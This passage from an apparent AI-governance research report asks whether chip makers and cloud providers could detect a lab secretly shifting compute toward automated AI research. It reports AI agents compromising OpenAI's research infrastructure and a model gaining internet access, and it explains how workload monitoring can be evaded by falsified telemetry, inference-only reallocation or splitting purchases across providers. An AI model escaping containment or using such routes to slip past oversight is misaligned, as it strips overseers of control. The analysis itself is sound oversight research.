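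A lab may be unable to switch some of the compute that serves its customers to research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's models through their own services, and Epoch AI notes that a developer may not have enough control over the machines running those services to use them for research. It estimates that these machines made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total compute in 2025, or about a quarter of the compute serving customers.

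The machines that the lab does control are fairly adaptable. An automated AI researcher is a trained model, so a machine that runs models for customers can run one instead. Using the machines for experiments may take more rearranging, especially if the lab has several kinds of chip. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic has spent years building software that assigns work to chips across its cloud providers. The company built it to reduce costs and its dependence on any one supplier, but the software would presumably also make a large reallocation easier.

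### Serving customers more cheaply

A lab might be able to free up computing power for research without turning customers away. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published in September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the lab in the example could serve the same customers equally well at a thirteenth of the cost, serving them would take fewer than 5 units instead of 60. Research would then have about 95 units, 2.4 times as much as before.

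This is an upper bound, and probably a generous one. Some of the fall in cost comes from newer chips, which the lab would have to buy. The rate also varies between tasks, and Chan and colleagues cite a range of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of capability and the test. The estimate also holds quality constant. A cheaper model that matches last year's best frees compute only if customers accept it, and many want the newest model.

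Customers also use more as prices fall. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that use is growing faster than costs are falling, so total spending keeps rising. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. If use grew tenfold while costs fell 13-fold, customers in the example would still need 46 of their 60 units.

A more cautious estimate, based on what the world's chips can do in practice, is that each unit of computing power could do about 1.8 times as much work running AI agents as it could a year earlier. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips may account for part of the gain, but the estimate leaves out the savings from smaller models that match older, larger ones.

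| What the lab does | Research compute if customers start with 60% | Research compute if customers start with 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Moves half of the customers' compute | 1.75 times | 1.33 times |
| Moves all of it | 2.5 times | 1.67 times |
| Serves the same use at a thirteenth of the cost | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Serves ten times the use at a thirteenth of the cost per use | 1.35 times | 1.15 times |
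| Gets 1.8 times as much inference from each unit, with the same use | 1.67 times | 1.3 times |

The right-hand column uses Anthropic's 2025 compute split. A lab that already spends most of its compute on research has less to gain from reallocation, whatever method it uses. A lab with a very successful product has more to gain, because it could move the machines serving its customers to research.

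### OpenAI's shift in August 2026

The clearest evidence of how quickly a lab can move compute comes from OpenAI's restrictions on its own research. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training. It brought the service back with many more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

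On August 7, preliminary evidence suggested that a new model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and OpenAI confined it to more secure research environments. In the following week, the number of GPUs allocated to models of Astra's class fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

These percentages imply that if the work OpenAI analysed used 100 units of compute before the new restrictions, about 25 went to Astra-class models and 75 to the others. A week later the figures were about 10 and 87. The total had fallen by only about 2%, because the other models had gained nearly 13 units. Researchers who could no longer use Astra had used the chips for other work, and OpenAI concludes that compute "remains valuable and flexible" when new controls are introduced.

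These figures cover only the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed, which is a fraction of its compute, and they describe a move from one kind of research to another. Taking machines from customers would be harder, because customers would complain. Still, OpenAI made the change in a week without planning it long in advance, so a deliberate reallocation could probably be at least as fast.

No outsider appears to have reported the August shift before OpenAI published the numbers on September 6. Two days later, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the pause and the restrictions, using information from the company. In a later pause, from September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. The company described this pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*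 in November 2026, and no outsider, including chip makers, cloud providers and utilities, seems to have reported it first.

Some outsiders may have noticed the pauses without reporting them. A cloud provider, for example, might have kept quiet about a client's business. But a pause should be easier to detect than a reallocation of computing power from customers to research, because a pause may leave some machines idle while a reallocation keeps them all busy. If outsiders missed the pauses, they would probably miss a reallocation too.

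People inside the company are a more likely source. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (The Irish Times, February 2026) reported that senior staff had left OpenAI over its emphasis on ChatGPT, and quoted a former employee. Those people had a reason to talk, because the company's priorities were moving away from research. If a lab instead moved compute toward research, its researchers would be getting what they wanted, and the unhappy staff would be those in sales and customer support, who might know only that capacity was short.

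### Capacity already on order

Labs also order compute years before they use it. Forlini reports that Anthropic has committed $417 billion to deals that start in 2026 or 2027 and last one to 20 years, and another $125 billion to $150 billion to capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. A lab that began to accelerate partway through such a program would keep receiving machines on dates it had agreed to before it knew how it would use them.

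Capacity already under contract could matter more than anything the lab takes from its customers. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled during 2025, from 0.6 gigawatts to 1.9 gigawatts. Suppose the lab in the example has contracts that will triple its 100 units over the next year, and it keeps its customers at 60. Research then has 240 units by the end of the year, six times as much as it started with. If capacity grows at a steady percentage rate, research has 2.8 times its starting amount after six months. The sixfold increase would be enough for ten times the pace even if σ is 0.5, in which case the lab needs 5.3 times its original experiment compute.

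The lab would only have stopped giving customers a share of the new capacity, without placing any new orders or taking machines from anyone. If inference took less computing power, the lab could even serve more customers on the same 60 units.

A lab may also have spare capacity at the start. Briefly's *OpenAI's 2026 'focus' is 'practical adoption'* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI acknowledges that capacity is sometimes ahead of use and sometimes behind it. A lab that began accelerating while capacity was ahead could use the surplus first.

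How much warning suppliers get therefore depends partly on when the acceleration starts. A lab with large deliveries due in the next few months could make a lot of progress before ordering more. A lab that had already put its latest delivery to use, and had little due for a year, would much sooner have to take computing power from its customers or buy more.

### What reallocation would cost

A lab that takes compute from customers loses the money they would have paid, and the loss can come quickly. In a filing quoted by Rubio-Licht, Anthropic describes its revenue as "primarily consumption-based", with much of it outside any long-term contract. Its own obligations last far longer. It expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about $448 billion of it before the end of 2030, and says it needs significant revenue growth to meet its commitments.

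Based on the third-quarter figures, a company of Anthropic's size that halved its service to customers could lose up to $8.5 billion a quarter, while its compute bill of nearly $10 billion stayed the same. Over six months it could lose up to $17 billion, which is less than half of what OpenAI raised in a single round in March 2025. A lab with enough cash could accept that loss for a few months if it believed the research would put it far ahead of its rivals, but to continue for years it would have to persuade investors to cover the difference.

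A lab could reduce this cost by rationing its smaller customers and protecting its large ones. Sacra reports that about 11,900 large customers provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026, and about 40 million smaller ones provided the other 26%. It is unclear how much compute the rationing would free, because small customers' share of compute use may differ a lot from their share of revenue.

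The lab could also raise prices, which would reduce use while bringing in more money from the customers who stayed. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have already cut back on Anthropic's coding product because of its cost. Higher prices or tighter limits would annoy customers, and some would go to a competitor, but they would have little reason to suspect an intelligence explosion. Axios reported in April 2026 that even record spending on data centers was not providing enough compute to meet demand, so an ordinary shortage would be the obvious explanation.

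## What chip makers and cloud providers can see

A lab that has used up its spare compute has to get more from somebody. Chip makers may learn of this first, because they take orders months before the chips start running. Cloud providers often learn later, but they know much more about what the lab does with the machines.

### Who buys the chips

Nvidia knows how many chips it sells, when, and to whom, but the buyer is often a cloud company or a server builder. Epoch AI estimates that around half of Nvidia's revenue from its flagship AI chips in 2023–2025 came from Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle. At a site under construction for OpenAI in New Mexico, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. OpenAI also has a six-year deal with TensorWave, a cloud company, for 457 megawatts of capacity built on AMD's chips (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave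 OpenAI deal*), so AMD's direct customer is presumably TensorWave.

A chip maker may still have some idea who is behind an order. Nvidia told investors that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting from its customers. Epoch AI thinks this was very likely OpenAI. But a cloud company that orders 100,000 chips might use them itself, rent them to one lab, or rent them to hundreds of smaller firms, and it can change its plans after delivery.

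Amazon sees more of the supply chain because it designs its own Trainium chips and rents them out. At a campus in Indiana built for Anthropic, it knows about the chips, the building and the contract. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon had installed about 700,000 Trainium chips there by the end of 2025.

A lab can also expand without anyone ordering new chips. The best-resourced frontier labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and a lab with enough money could rent some of the rest. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported on May 20 that Anthropic would pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, with capacity increasing in May and June. If SpaceX already had the chips, chip makers would have seen no new order from the deal.

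### How long new chips take

Epoch AI assumes that chips start running between six weeks and six months after Nvidia records the sale, with three months as the central estimate. If Nvidia has no chips in stock, manufacturing and packaging add further months before the sale.

A lab that began to accelerate in January and ordered chips immediately might not be using them until the second half of the year. A five-month intelligence explosion, like the one Forethought used to study retraining, would be over by then. The chip maker would have seen the order early, but a lab in a hurry would first try to rent machines that were already running from a cloud provider.

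### What a cloud provider records

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud providers help regulators oversee AI companies, much as banks help catch money laundering. They studied whether this was feasible by examining providers' privacy policies and interviewing six providers. The first two columns below summarise what they found about the data, and the third gives its likely use in judging whether a lab is accelerating.

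| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chips reserved and hours used | Yes, for billing, and customers can hardly falsify it | Growth in rented capacity |
| Power draw and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the machines are busy, and signs of a large training run |
| How hard each chip and its memory are working | Some providers collect it | Whether the chip is training a model or running one |
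| Code, data and model settings | Normally not, by design | What the lab is working on |

Billing records are of limited use because labs often pay for reserved capacity even if they leave it idle. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276B whether or not it uses the capacity. Its minimum bill would therefore be the same if it moved every machine from serving customers to research. To notice the change, a provider would have to look at how the machines were being used.

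Amazon, Google and Microsoft also know how much their customers use the Anthropic models they resell. If that use stayed flat while the machines Anthropic rented for itself became much busier, the provider might suspect that the extra work was research. But most of the demand for Anthropic's models comes from its direct customers, whose use might have grown in the same period.

### Telling training from inference

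Training and inference use chips differently. In inference, which means running a model, the chip passes data through the model once, in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each of the model's internal values should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy for the same amount of text. In large training runs, thousands of chips also exchange results in regular patterns.

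Researchers can use these differences to classify workloads, meaning the jobs that a machine runs, without reading any code. Heim and colleagues describe a classifier that distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, using a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. They warn that researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, so workloads in real data centers would be harder to classify. They also think even a 5% error rate may be too high if the provider has to report suspicious customers to a regulator.

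Later work has reduced the errors. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They ran 162 workloads on nine chip models, and their classifier was 98.2% accurate at separating training from everything else, using only a few seconds of data. A lab that controls its own machines could defeat this method by falsifying the readings, unless the hardware prevented it.

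A probe outside the chip does not rely on those readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured electric current ten million times a second while chips ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. From five seconds of data, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models the classifier had not seen. Both teams also tried to disguise training as something else, and their detectors usually still caught it after being retrained on other disguises.

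The remaining errors matter less for judging whether a lab is accelerating than they would for accusing a customer. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier catches 98.9% of training and wrongly labels 3.1% of other work as training. If 40% of a lab's chips were training models, the classifier would label about 41% as training. If the lab then moved chips from serving customers to running experiments until 70% were training, the classifier would label about 70% as training. The provider could still notice the shift even if the classifier mislabeled thousands of chips.

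This assumes that the classifier works as well on a whole fleet as it did in Rahman and Tajdari's tests, which used at most eight chips at a time. Labs may also make training and inference harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces many attempts at a task before each update, so much of the training consists of inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that classification will become less reliable if the two become more similar.

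### Telling customers from research agents

It is much harder to tell who is using the inference. A customer's coding agent and a lab's own research agent can run the same model on the same kind of chip and write the same kind of text, so their power use would look almost identical.

A provider could look for indirect clues in network traffic. Customers' requests arrive from the internet and probably rise and fall with the working day, while research agents take their instructions from inside the lab and can work all night. But customers also leave agents running overnight, and a lab can fill quiet hours with other work.

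Traffic volume doesn't help the provider much either. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimated that OpenAI could generate 10^13 tokens a day. At about four bytes each, that is 40 terabytes a day, or roughly 4 gigabits a second, for the entire company. A single network port on a recent AI server can carry about a hundred times as much. Formatting and encryption would add to the traffic, but it would still be so small that the lab's backups and data transfers could easily hide a change in it.

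Whether a provider could notice a speed-up depends on how the lab achieves it. If the lab mostly wants more AI systems doing research, it can run them on machines that used to serve customers, and a classifier that distinguishes training from inference will label the work as inference both before and after. If the lab mostly needs more experiments, it will move machines from inference to training, and the provider has a good chance of seeing the change.

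A provider could find out more with the lab's help. Heim and colleagues suggest that "confidential computing", which uses protected areas of a chip, might eventually let customers prove facts about their work without revealing their code or data. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of twenty ways to monitor and control inference, finds that commercial platforms already have many of the necessary tools. These tools work much less well against a capable operator who doesn't cooperate, or on hardware that the operator runs itself.

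### Whether research needs enough compute to stand out

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could enforce an international ban on some AI research. He argues that the need for compute would help them, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Anyone trying to advance frontier AI would therefore need bigger experiments, which would make them easier to detect.

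Scher also gives evidence against relying on this. He cites an analysis of the new methods used in two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed around half of the methods with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. He considers a cluster that small effectively undetectable. The argument works only for research that has to be tested at scale, and Scher says it is "not publicly established" how much compute limits frontier research. The high and low estimates of σ differ on the same question.

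The argument is weaker still when there is no ban. Under the agreement Scher has in mind, inspectors would be looking for banned experiments, but without a ban a frontier lab runs its experiments openly. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and used roughly half of its compute for research and development. That half could run more than 100,000 eight-chip experiments at once. A provider would notice only if the lab needed many more large experiments than before.

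### Labs without an outside cloud provider

Forlini reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centers. If Anthropic bought the chips for them directly, chip makers would see its orders more clearly, because the orders would be in its own name. But no cloud provider would have records of how Anthropic used those machines.

Google DeepMind's parent company designs many of the lab's chips, owns its data centers and decides how much compute it gets. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google has about a quarter of the world's AI compute. In 2025, around half of Google's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business and the rest to other uses. Epoch AI's central estimates are that DeepMind got 35% of the cloud half, mainly to run its models for business customers, and 57% of the other half.

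On those figures, DeepMind has 46% of the total. If Google gave it all of the non-cloud half, DeepMind would have about 68%, or 1.5 times its current share. Taking the machines from products such as search and advertising would be expensive, but Google would not need to buy chips or ask anyone's permission. Google also rents compute to Anthropic, so it can see some of that rival's activity, but no outside cloud provider can see DeepMind's in a similar way.

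### Buying from several providers

Labs that rent computing power usually have more than one provider. Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, according to Sean. It also rents from SpaceX and CoreWeave. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found a further commitment of about $11.6 billion to Akamai in Akamai's filings but not in Anthropic's prospectus.

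A large increase in a lab's demand is easy to miss when the lab uses more than one provider. If a lab expands by 50% and places the whole order with a new provider, its existing providers see no change. The new provider gains a large customer but doesn't know how much that customer was using before.

Splitting work between providers can also create false alarms. Suppose a lab rents 50 units of compute from each of two providers, and uses 30 for customers and 20 for research at each. It then moves 20 units of customer work from the first provider to the second, and 20 units of research from the second to the first. The first provider sees research double from 20 units to 40, and only someone with both providers' records would know that the lab's total research hasn't changed.

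Research on this problem has mostly considered how developers could use it to avoid legal limits on training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that a run split among several clouds would be hard to detect unless the providers shared information. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) had already proposed a way for providers to share information to identify customers who split their purchases among several of them. The labs' ordinary purchasing creates the same difficulty, even if they aren't trying to hide anything.

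### How much compute each lab has

Outsiders can try to estimate a lab's total compute from public information. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) does this for five labs, counting the compute they use for research, training and inference. It converts different chips into H100-equivalents by comparing the number of operations they can perform.

| Lab | Central estimate, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main evidence |
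|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Power capacity disclosed by OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and an estimate of DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and an estimate of the lab's share |
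| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Capacity of its data centers |

The estimate for OpenAI is one of the better supported. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and Epoch AI used Nvidia's sales to work out which chips it was probably powering. As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported spending on cloud compute by rental prices and got 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives a figure about a third higher.

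The Anthropic estimate relies on a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. Epoch AI suggests several explanations, including cheaper chips and growth that came late in the year. For DeepMind and Meta, the largest uncertainty is how the parent company divides its chips, and Epoch AI admits that estimating this involves a good deal of guesswork.

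If OpenAI doubled its experiment compute without taking any from other uses, its total would rise by nearly half, to about 2.6 million H100-equivalents. That is above the top of the range, so Epoch AI might notice the increase if OpenAI made a new disclosure. But OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled during 2025, and at that rate ordinary growth would add the same amount in about three and a half months.

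The estimates also take months to appear. Epoch AI published its end-of-2025 figures on September 9, 2026, more than eight months later. In Chan, Winter and colleagues' example of an acceleration, software quality doubles twice in the first eight months.

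## Whether suppliers would report or conceal a client's unusual demand

A lab's suppliers can see its demand change months before outside researchers can estimate the change. The public would get that early warning only if a supplier disclosed what it saw, and suppliers have strong commercial reasons to keep a client's business confidential.

### From noticing to telling

A supplier would first have to notice that a client's demand was unusual. It would then have to work out what the demand meant, and decide whether to ask the client about it and whether to tell anyone else. If it stopped at any of these steps, nobody outside the two organizations would get a warning.

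Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supplier has an 80% chance of noticing the change and, if it does, a 30% chance of suspecting faster research rather than ordinary growth. If it suspects this, it has a 50% chance of asking the client and finding the answer unconvincing, and then a 20% chance of telling someone outside. The chance of a warning is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 2.4%. With five such suppliers acting independently, the chance that at least one speaks is 11%. Real suppliers have similar contracts and reasons for silence, so they would tend to keep quiet together, and the chance would be lower.

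A supplier would struggle to interpret a client's unusual demand because labs already say they are trying to automate research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails. If a cloud provider saw Anthropic's research agents getting busier, this would be consistent with what the company had told investors it would do.

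Heavy use of compute for research is also normal. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and development, which puts customers at about a fifth of the total. However, Sean's quarterly figures imply a total bill of only about $5.6 billion in the second quarter, so the $9.7 billion may be the whole bill for the half-year, and the customers' share may be closer to a quarter. Either share is well below the 40% that Epoch AI estimated for 2025. Dropping every customer would increase Anthropic's research compute by only a quarter to a third, so it would need its suppliers' help sooner than the 2025 figures suggest.

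The supplier would probably ask some questions, since it has to plan its own capacity. It might ask how much the lab will need next year, and the lab could truthfully answer that it needs a lot more for research. It would be unusual for the supplier to ask what the research has achieved, and the lab would have no reason to tell it.

Even a worried supplier might not know whom to tell. A lab breaks no law by getting better at research, so there is no obvious agency to call. An employee who had concerns would probably first tell a manager whose job is to keep the lab as a customer.

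### What suppliers stand to lose

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) tallies signed contracts for AI compute at face value. OpenAI's contracts total $730.4 billion and Anthropic's total $671.5 billion. Some suppliers depend on one of these labs for a large part of their backlog, which is contracted revenue they have not yet earned.

The table combines this tally with figures that Sean and Cape Fear Advisors took from company filings. The shareholding values come from *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and are based on Anthropic's November listing price of $83 a share.

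| Supplier | Lab | Contracted spending | What the lab is worth to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Anthropic | At least $121.3 billion, 2026–2033 | A 13.4% stake worth about $147 billion |
| Amazon | Anthropic | At least $110 billion, 2026–2036 | About 19% of its cloud backlog, and a 14.6% stake worth about $161 billion |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | $250 billion | Most of the roughly $300 billion in the tally for Microsoft |
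| Microsoft | Anthropic | At least $44.9 billion, 2026–2033 | Shares bought when Anthropic listed |
| Oracle | OpenAI | About $300 billion | Equal to about 45% of its $664 billion backlog |
| Nscale | Anthropic | Up to $44.6 billion | About 43% of its contracts, and 1,352 times its revenue in 2025 |

Oracle and Nscale, a young cloud company, would be in serious trouble if these clients left. Amazon and Google could survive losing a contract, but they also own shares in Anthropic. If an alarm about Anthropic cut its share price by 10%, Amazon's stake would lose about $16 billion, more than the average of $11 billion a year that Anthropic has to pay Amazon.

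An alarm might not reduce the share price. Investors could treat faster research as excellent news and fear instead that a government would slow it down. A supplier that owned shares would then have a reason to want investors, but not officials, to hear about the acceleration.

Anthropic now has shareholders in most of its supply chain. When it listed, seven suppliers agreed to buy $26 billion of its shares, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, and the others were AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of TSMC. These companies variously design chips, make them, supply their memory and rent them out.

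Broadcom, which helps design Google's chips, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt instead of cash for leased chips, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The interest is added to the debt, so Broadcom needs Anthropic to do well for years before it gets its money. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found that Broadcom also guarantees $29 billion of the debt of a separate entity that bought Google chips and leases them to Anthropic.

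Confidentiality clauses could make it very costly for a supplier to report a client's unusual demand. Rijo notes that Anthropic blacked out large parts of the contracts it filed, including chip prices and the amounts of capacity behind Amazon's funding. Anthropic cannot easily escape its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, but AIStockWire points out that it can end each contract if the supplier commits a material breach and does not fix it. Whether a leak would count depends on the contract's wording, but a supplier cannot easily fix a leak once the information is public. The supplier's lawyers would have to consider that a warning might release the client from tens of billions of dollars of payments.

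A supplier might also fear that the client would take its next order to a rival. SpaceX is exposed because either side can end its $1.25-billion-a-month contract with Anthropic on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg. Compute is scarce now, so SpaceX could probably find another tenant. A company that has borrowed heavily to build for one lab would find it harder to replace that client.

A supplier that reported its suspicion could also be wrong, and would then have broken a client's confidence and frightened its own shareholders over an ordinary expansion. It would be unlikely to face any penalty for staying silent, even if its suspicion was right, because nobody had asked it to watch.

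### What might make a supplier speak

Amazon and Google sell models that compete with Anthropic's. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that these cloud providers may learn things about its operations that help their competing work, and that they may put their own need for compute first.

This rivalry gives a supplier a reason to act on what it learns, but not necessarily to publish it. A cloud provider that suspected a breakthrough could reserve its best chips for its own lab, or try to work out what its client was doing and copy it. A public warning would give up that advantage, and any regulation that followed would probably restrict the supplier's models too. An outsider might notice the provider refusing capacity to a client that was willing to pay, but during a shortage that would look normal.

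A supplier might be more willing to report a client's unusual demand if it thought the client would soon stop needing it. Amazon and Google can do little as shareholders to restrain Anthropic, because the shares held mainly by its business partners carry almost no voting rights, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). They could go to the government instead. But their shares would become far more valuable if Anthropic pulled ahead of its competitors, which would partly make up for losing its business.

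Google's funding arrangement with Anthropic gives Google another reason to ask questions. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. If Anthropic moved so much compute from customers to research that it missed a revenue target, Google would find out and could withhold money. Outsiders might not know, because Anthropic redacted the targets.

Suppliers that are public companies also owe information to their own shareholders. According to Cape Fear Advisors, US accounting rules set a disclosure threshold for customers that provide at least 10% of a year's revenue, and companies report their backlog only as a total. These disclosures do not usually name the customer. Sean (2026) found in *Customer Concentration, Explained* that, in the quarter to September 2026, one customer provided 30% of CoreWeave's revenue and one provided 33% of the revenue of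 Nebius, another cloud company. The filings identify these customers by letter.

Suppliers sometimes have to disclose more. SpaceX disclosed Anthropic's monthly payments when it filed to list its shares. CoreWeave announced a multi-year deal with Anthropic in a press release, but Cape Fear Advisors could not find the deal, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in any of CoreWeave's securities filings. Disclosure duties can reveal a large new contract, but not a reallocation of capacity the client already has.

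Export controls put the strongest legal pressure on suppliers by forbidding them to sell certain chips to certain buyers. Two cases show how suppliers behaved when they could be penalized for staying silent.

### TSMC and Huawei

In October 2024 TSMC told the US Commerce Department that chips it had made for a customer might have reached Huawei, a Chinese company under US trade restrictions. TSMC seems to have learned of the problem from an outside research firm, TechInsights. According to Reuters' *TSMC told US of chip in Huawei product after TechInsights finding* (2024), TechInsights had taken apart a Huawei product, found a TSMC chip inside and informed TSMC before publishing.

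TrendForce's *TSMC Alerts U.S. to Possible AI Chip Violation Involving Huawei's 910B* (2024) gives a different account, in which TSMC reportedly went to the department after receiving an order for a chip similar to Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. Both accounts could be true if TSMC rechecked its orders after hearing from TechInsights. But by then one of its chips was already inside a finished Huawei product, so TSMC had failed to stop at least one order.

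TSMC acted quickly once it knew. Taiwan's economic ministry said that TSMC had shipped nothing to the customer since October 11, according to Fortune's *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024). TSMC had told the ministry about the possible breach of export controls, but had not identified the customer.

The public learned of TSMC's notice to the US government on October 22, about two weeks after TSMC gave it, according to SiliconANGLE's *TSMC notifies US of potential attempt to make Huawei chip* (2024). Journalists had already reported by then that the Commerce Department was investigating. Wccftech's *TSMC Confirms It Notified US About Shipping Chip To Banned Company* names the customer as Sophgo, a Chinese firm, and cites a report that TSMC could face a $1 billion fine.

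### Nvidia and smuggled chips

Nvidia took much longer to acknowledge that its chips were being smuggled. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that there was no evidence of anyone diverting AI chips. On December 3, 2026, he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China.

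Huang said that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was improving its safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026), he explained that the supply chain is "very complicated", which is plausible because Nvidia often does not sell to the final user. His testimony does not prove that Nvidia knew about the smuggling when it was playing it down. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying about the company's sales to China, but he denies any wrongdoing by Nvidia.

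An outside observer should have learned almost nothing from Nvidia's denials, whether the company was dishonest or badly informed. Nvidia would have lost sales if governments had tightened the rules, so it had a reason to deny smuggling whether or not it was happening. Its later acknowledgement was much better evidence because it went against the company's interests. But that came two days after House lawmakers had questioned Huang for more than 11 hours, so an observer who relied on Nvidia to disclose the problem would have had to wait until Congress pressed the company.

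### A lawful client that buys more

In both cases the supplier had more reason to speak than it would have with an American lab. Export controls list forbidden buyers, set penalties and put an agency in charge. A supplier that learns a forbidden buyer has its chips knows that something is wrong and whom to tell. If an American lab orders more than expected, the supplier has no rule to judge the order by and no fine to avoid by reporting it.

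Outsiders such as TechInsights could also buy a Huawei product and take it apart, and TSMC could not have stopped them. But a lab that used its chips to speed up research might sell nothing that revealed this. Unless a researcher at the lab or a technician at the cloud provider talked, outsiders would have no evidence that could force the supplier to respond.

A cloud provider, however, knows that its client is OpenAI or Anthropic and deals with it all the time, whereas smugglers hide who they are. It would therefore be more likely to notice a change than TSMC was to recognise Huawei behind another customer's order. Reporting the change would also be less embarrassing, because a cloud provider could say that a client had grown without admitting any wrongdoing, while Nvidia's admission invited questions about its own conduct.

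The cases are therefore weak evidence about whether a supplier would notice an acceleration, but fairly good evidence about whether it would volunteer the information. TSMC reported promptly after someone else had found the evidence, and Nvidia resisted for at least a year and a half while the evidence mounted. If the client were acting lawfully, the supplier would have no penalties to fear for staying silent, and its contracts would still discourage it from speaking.

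### Rules aimed at other problems

The US has considered several rules for suppliers, mostly to keep chips and computing power away from China. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. The proposal would also have required providers to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

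Under the proposed rule, officials would learn nothing about OpenAI or Anthropic, because they are American customers. The rule also wouldn't reveal that a foreign lab had accelerated by running more research agents, because the duty to report applied only to training. The customer checks were based on an executive order from January 2021, and the reports on AI training were based on another from October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

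Concern about foreign customers persists. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, describes reports that Chinese developers use American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Remote use gives developers the computing power without anyone smuggling chips into China.

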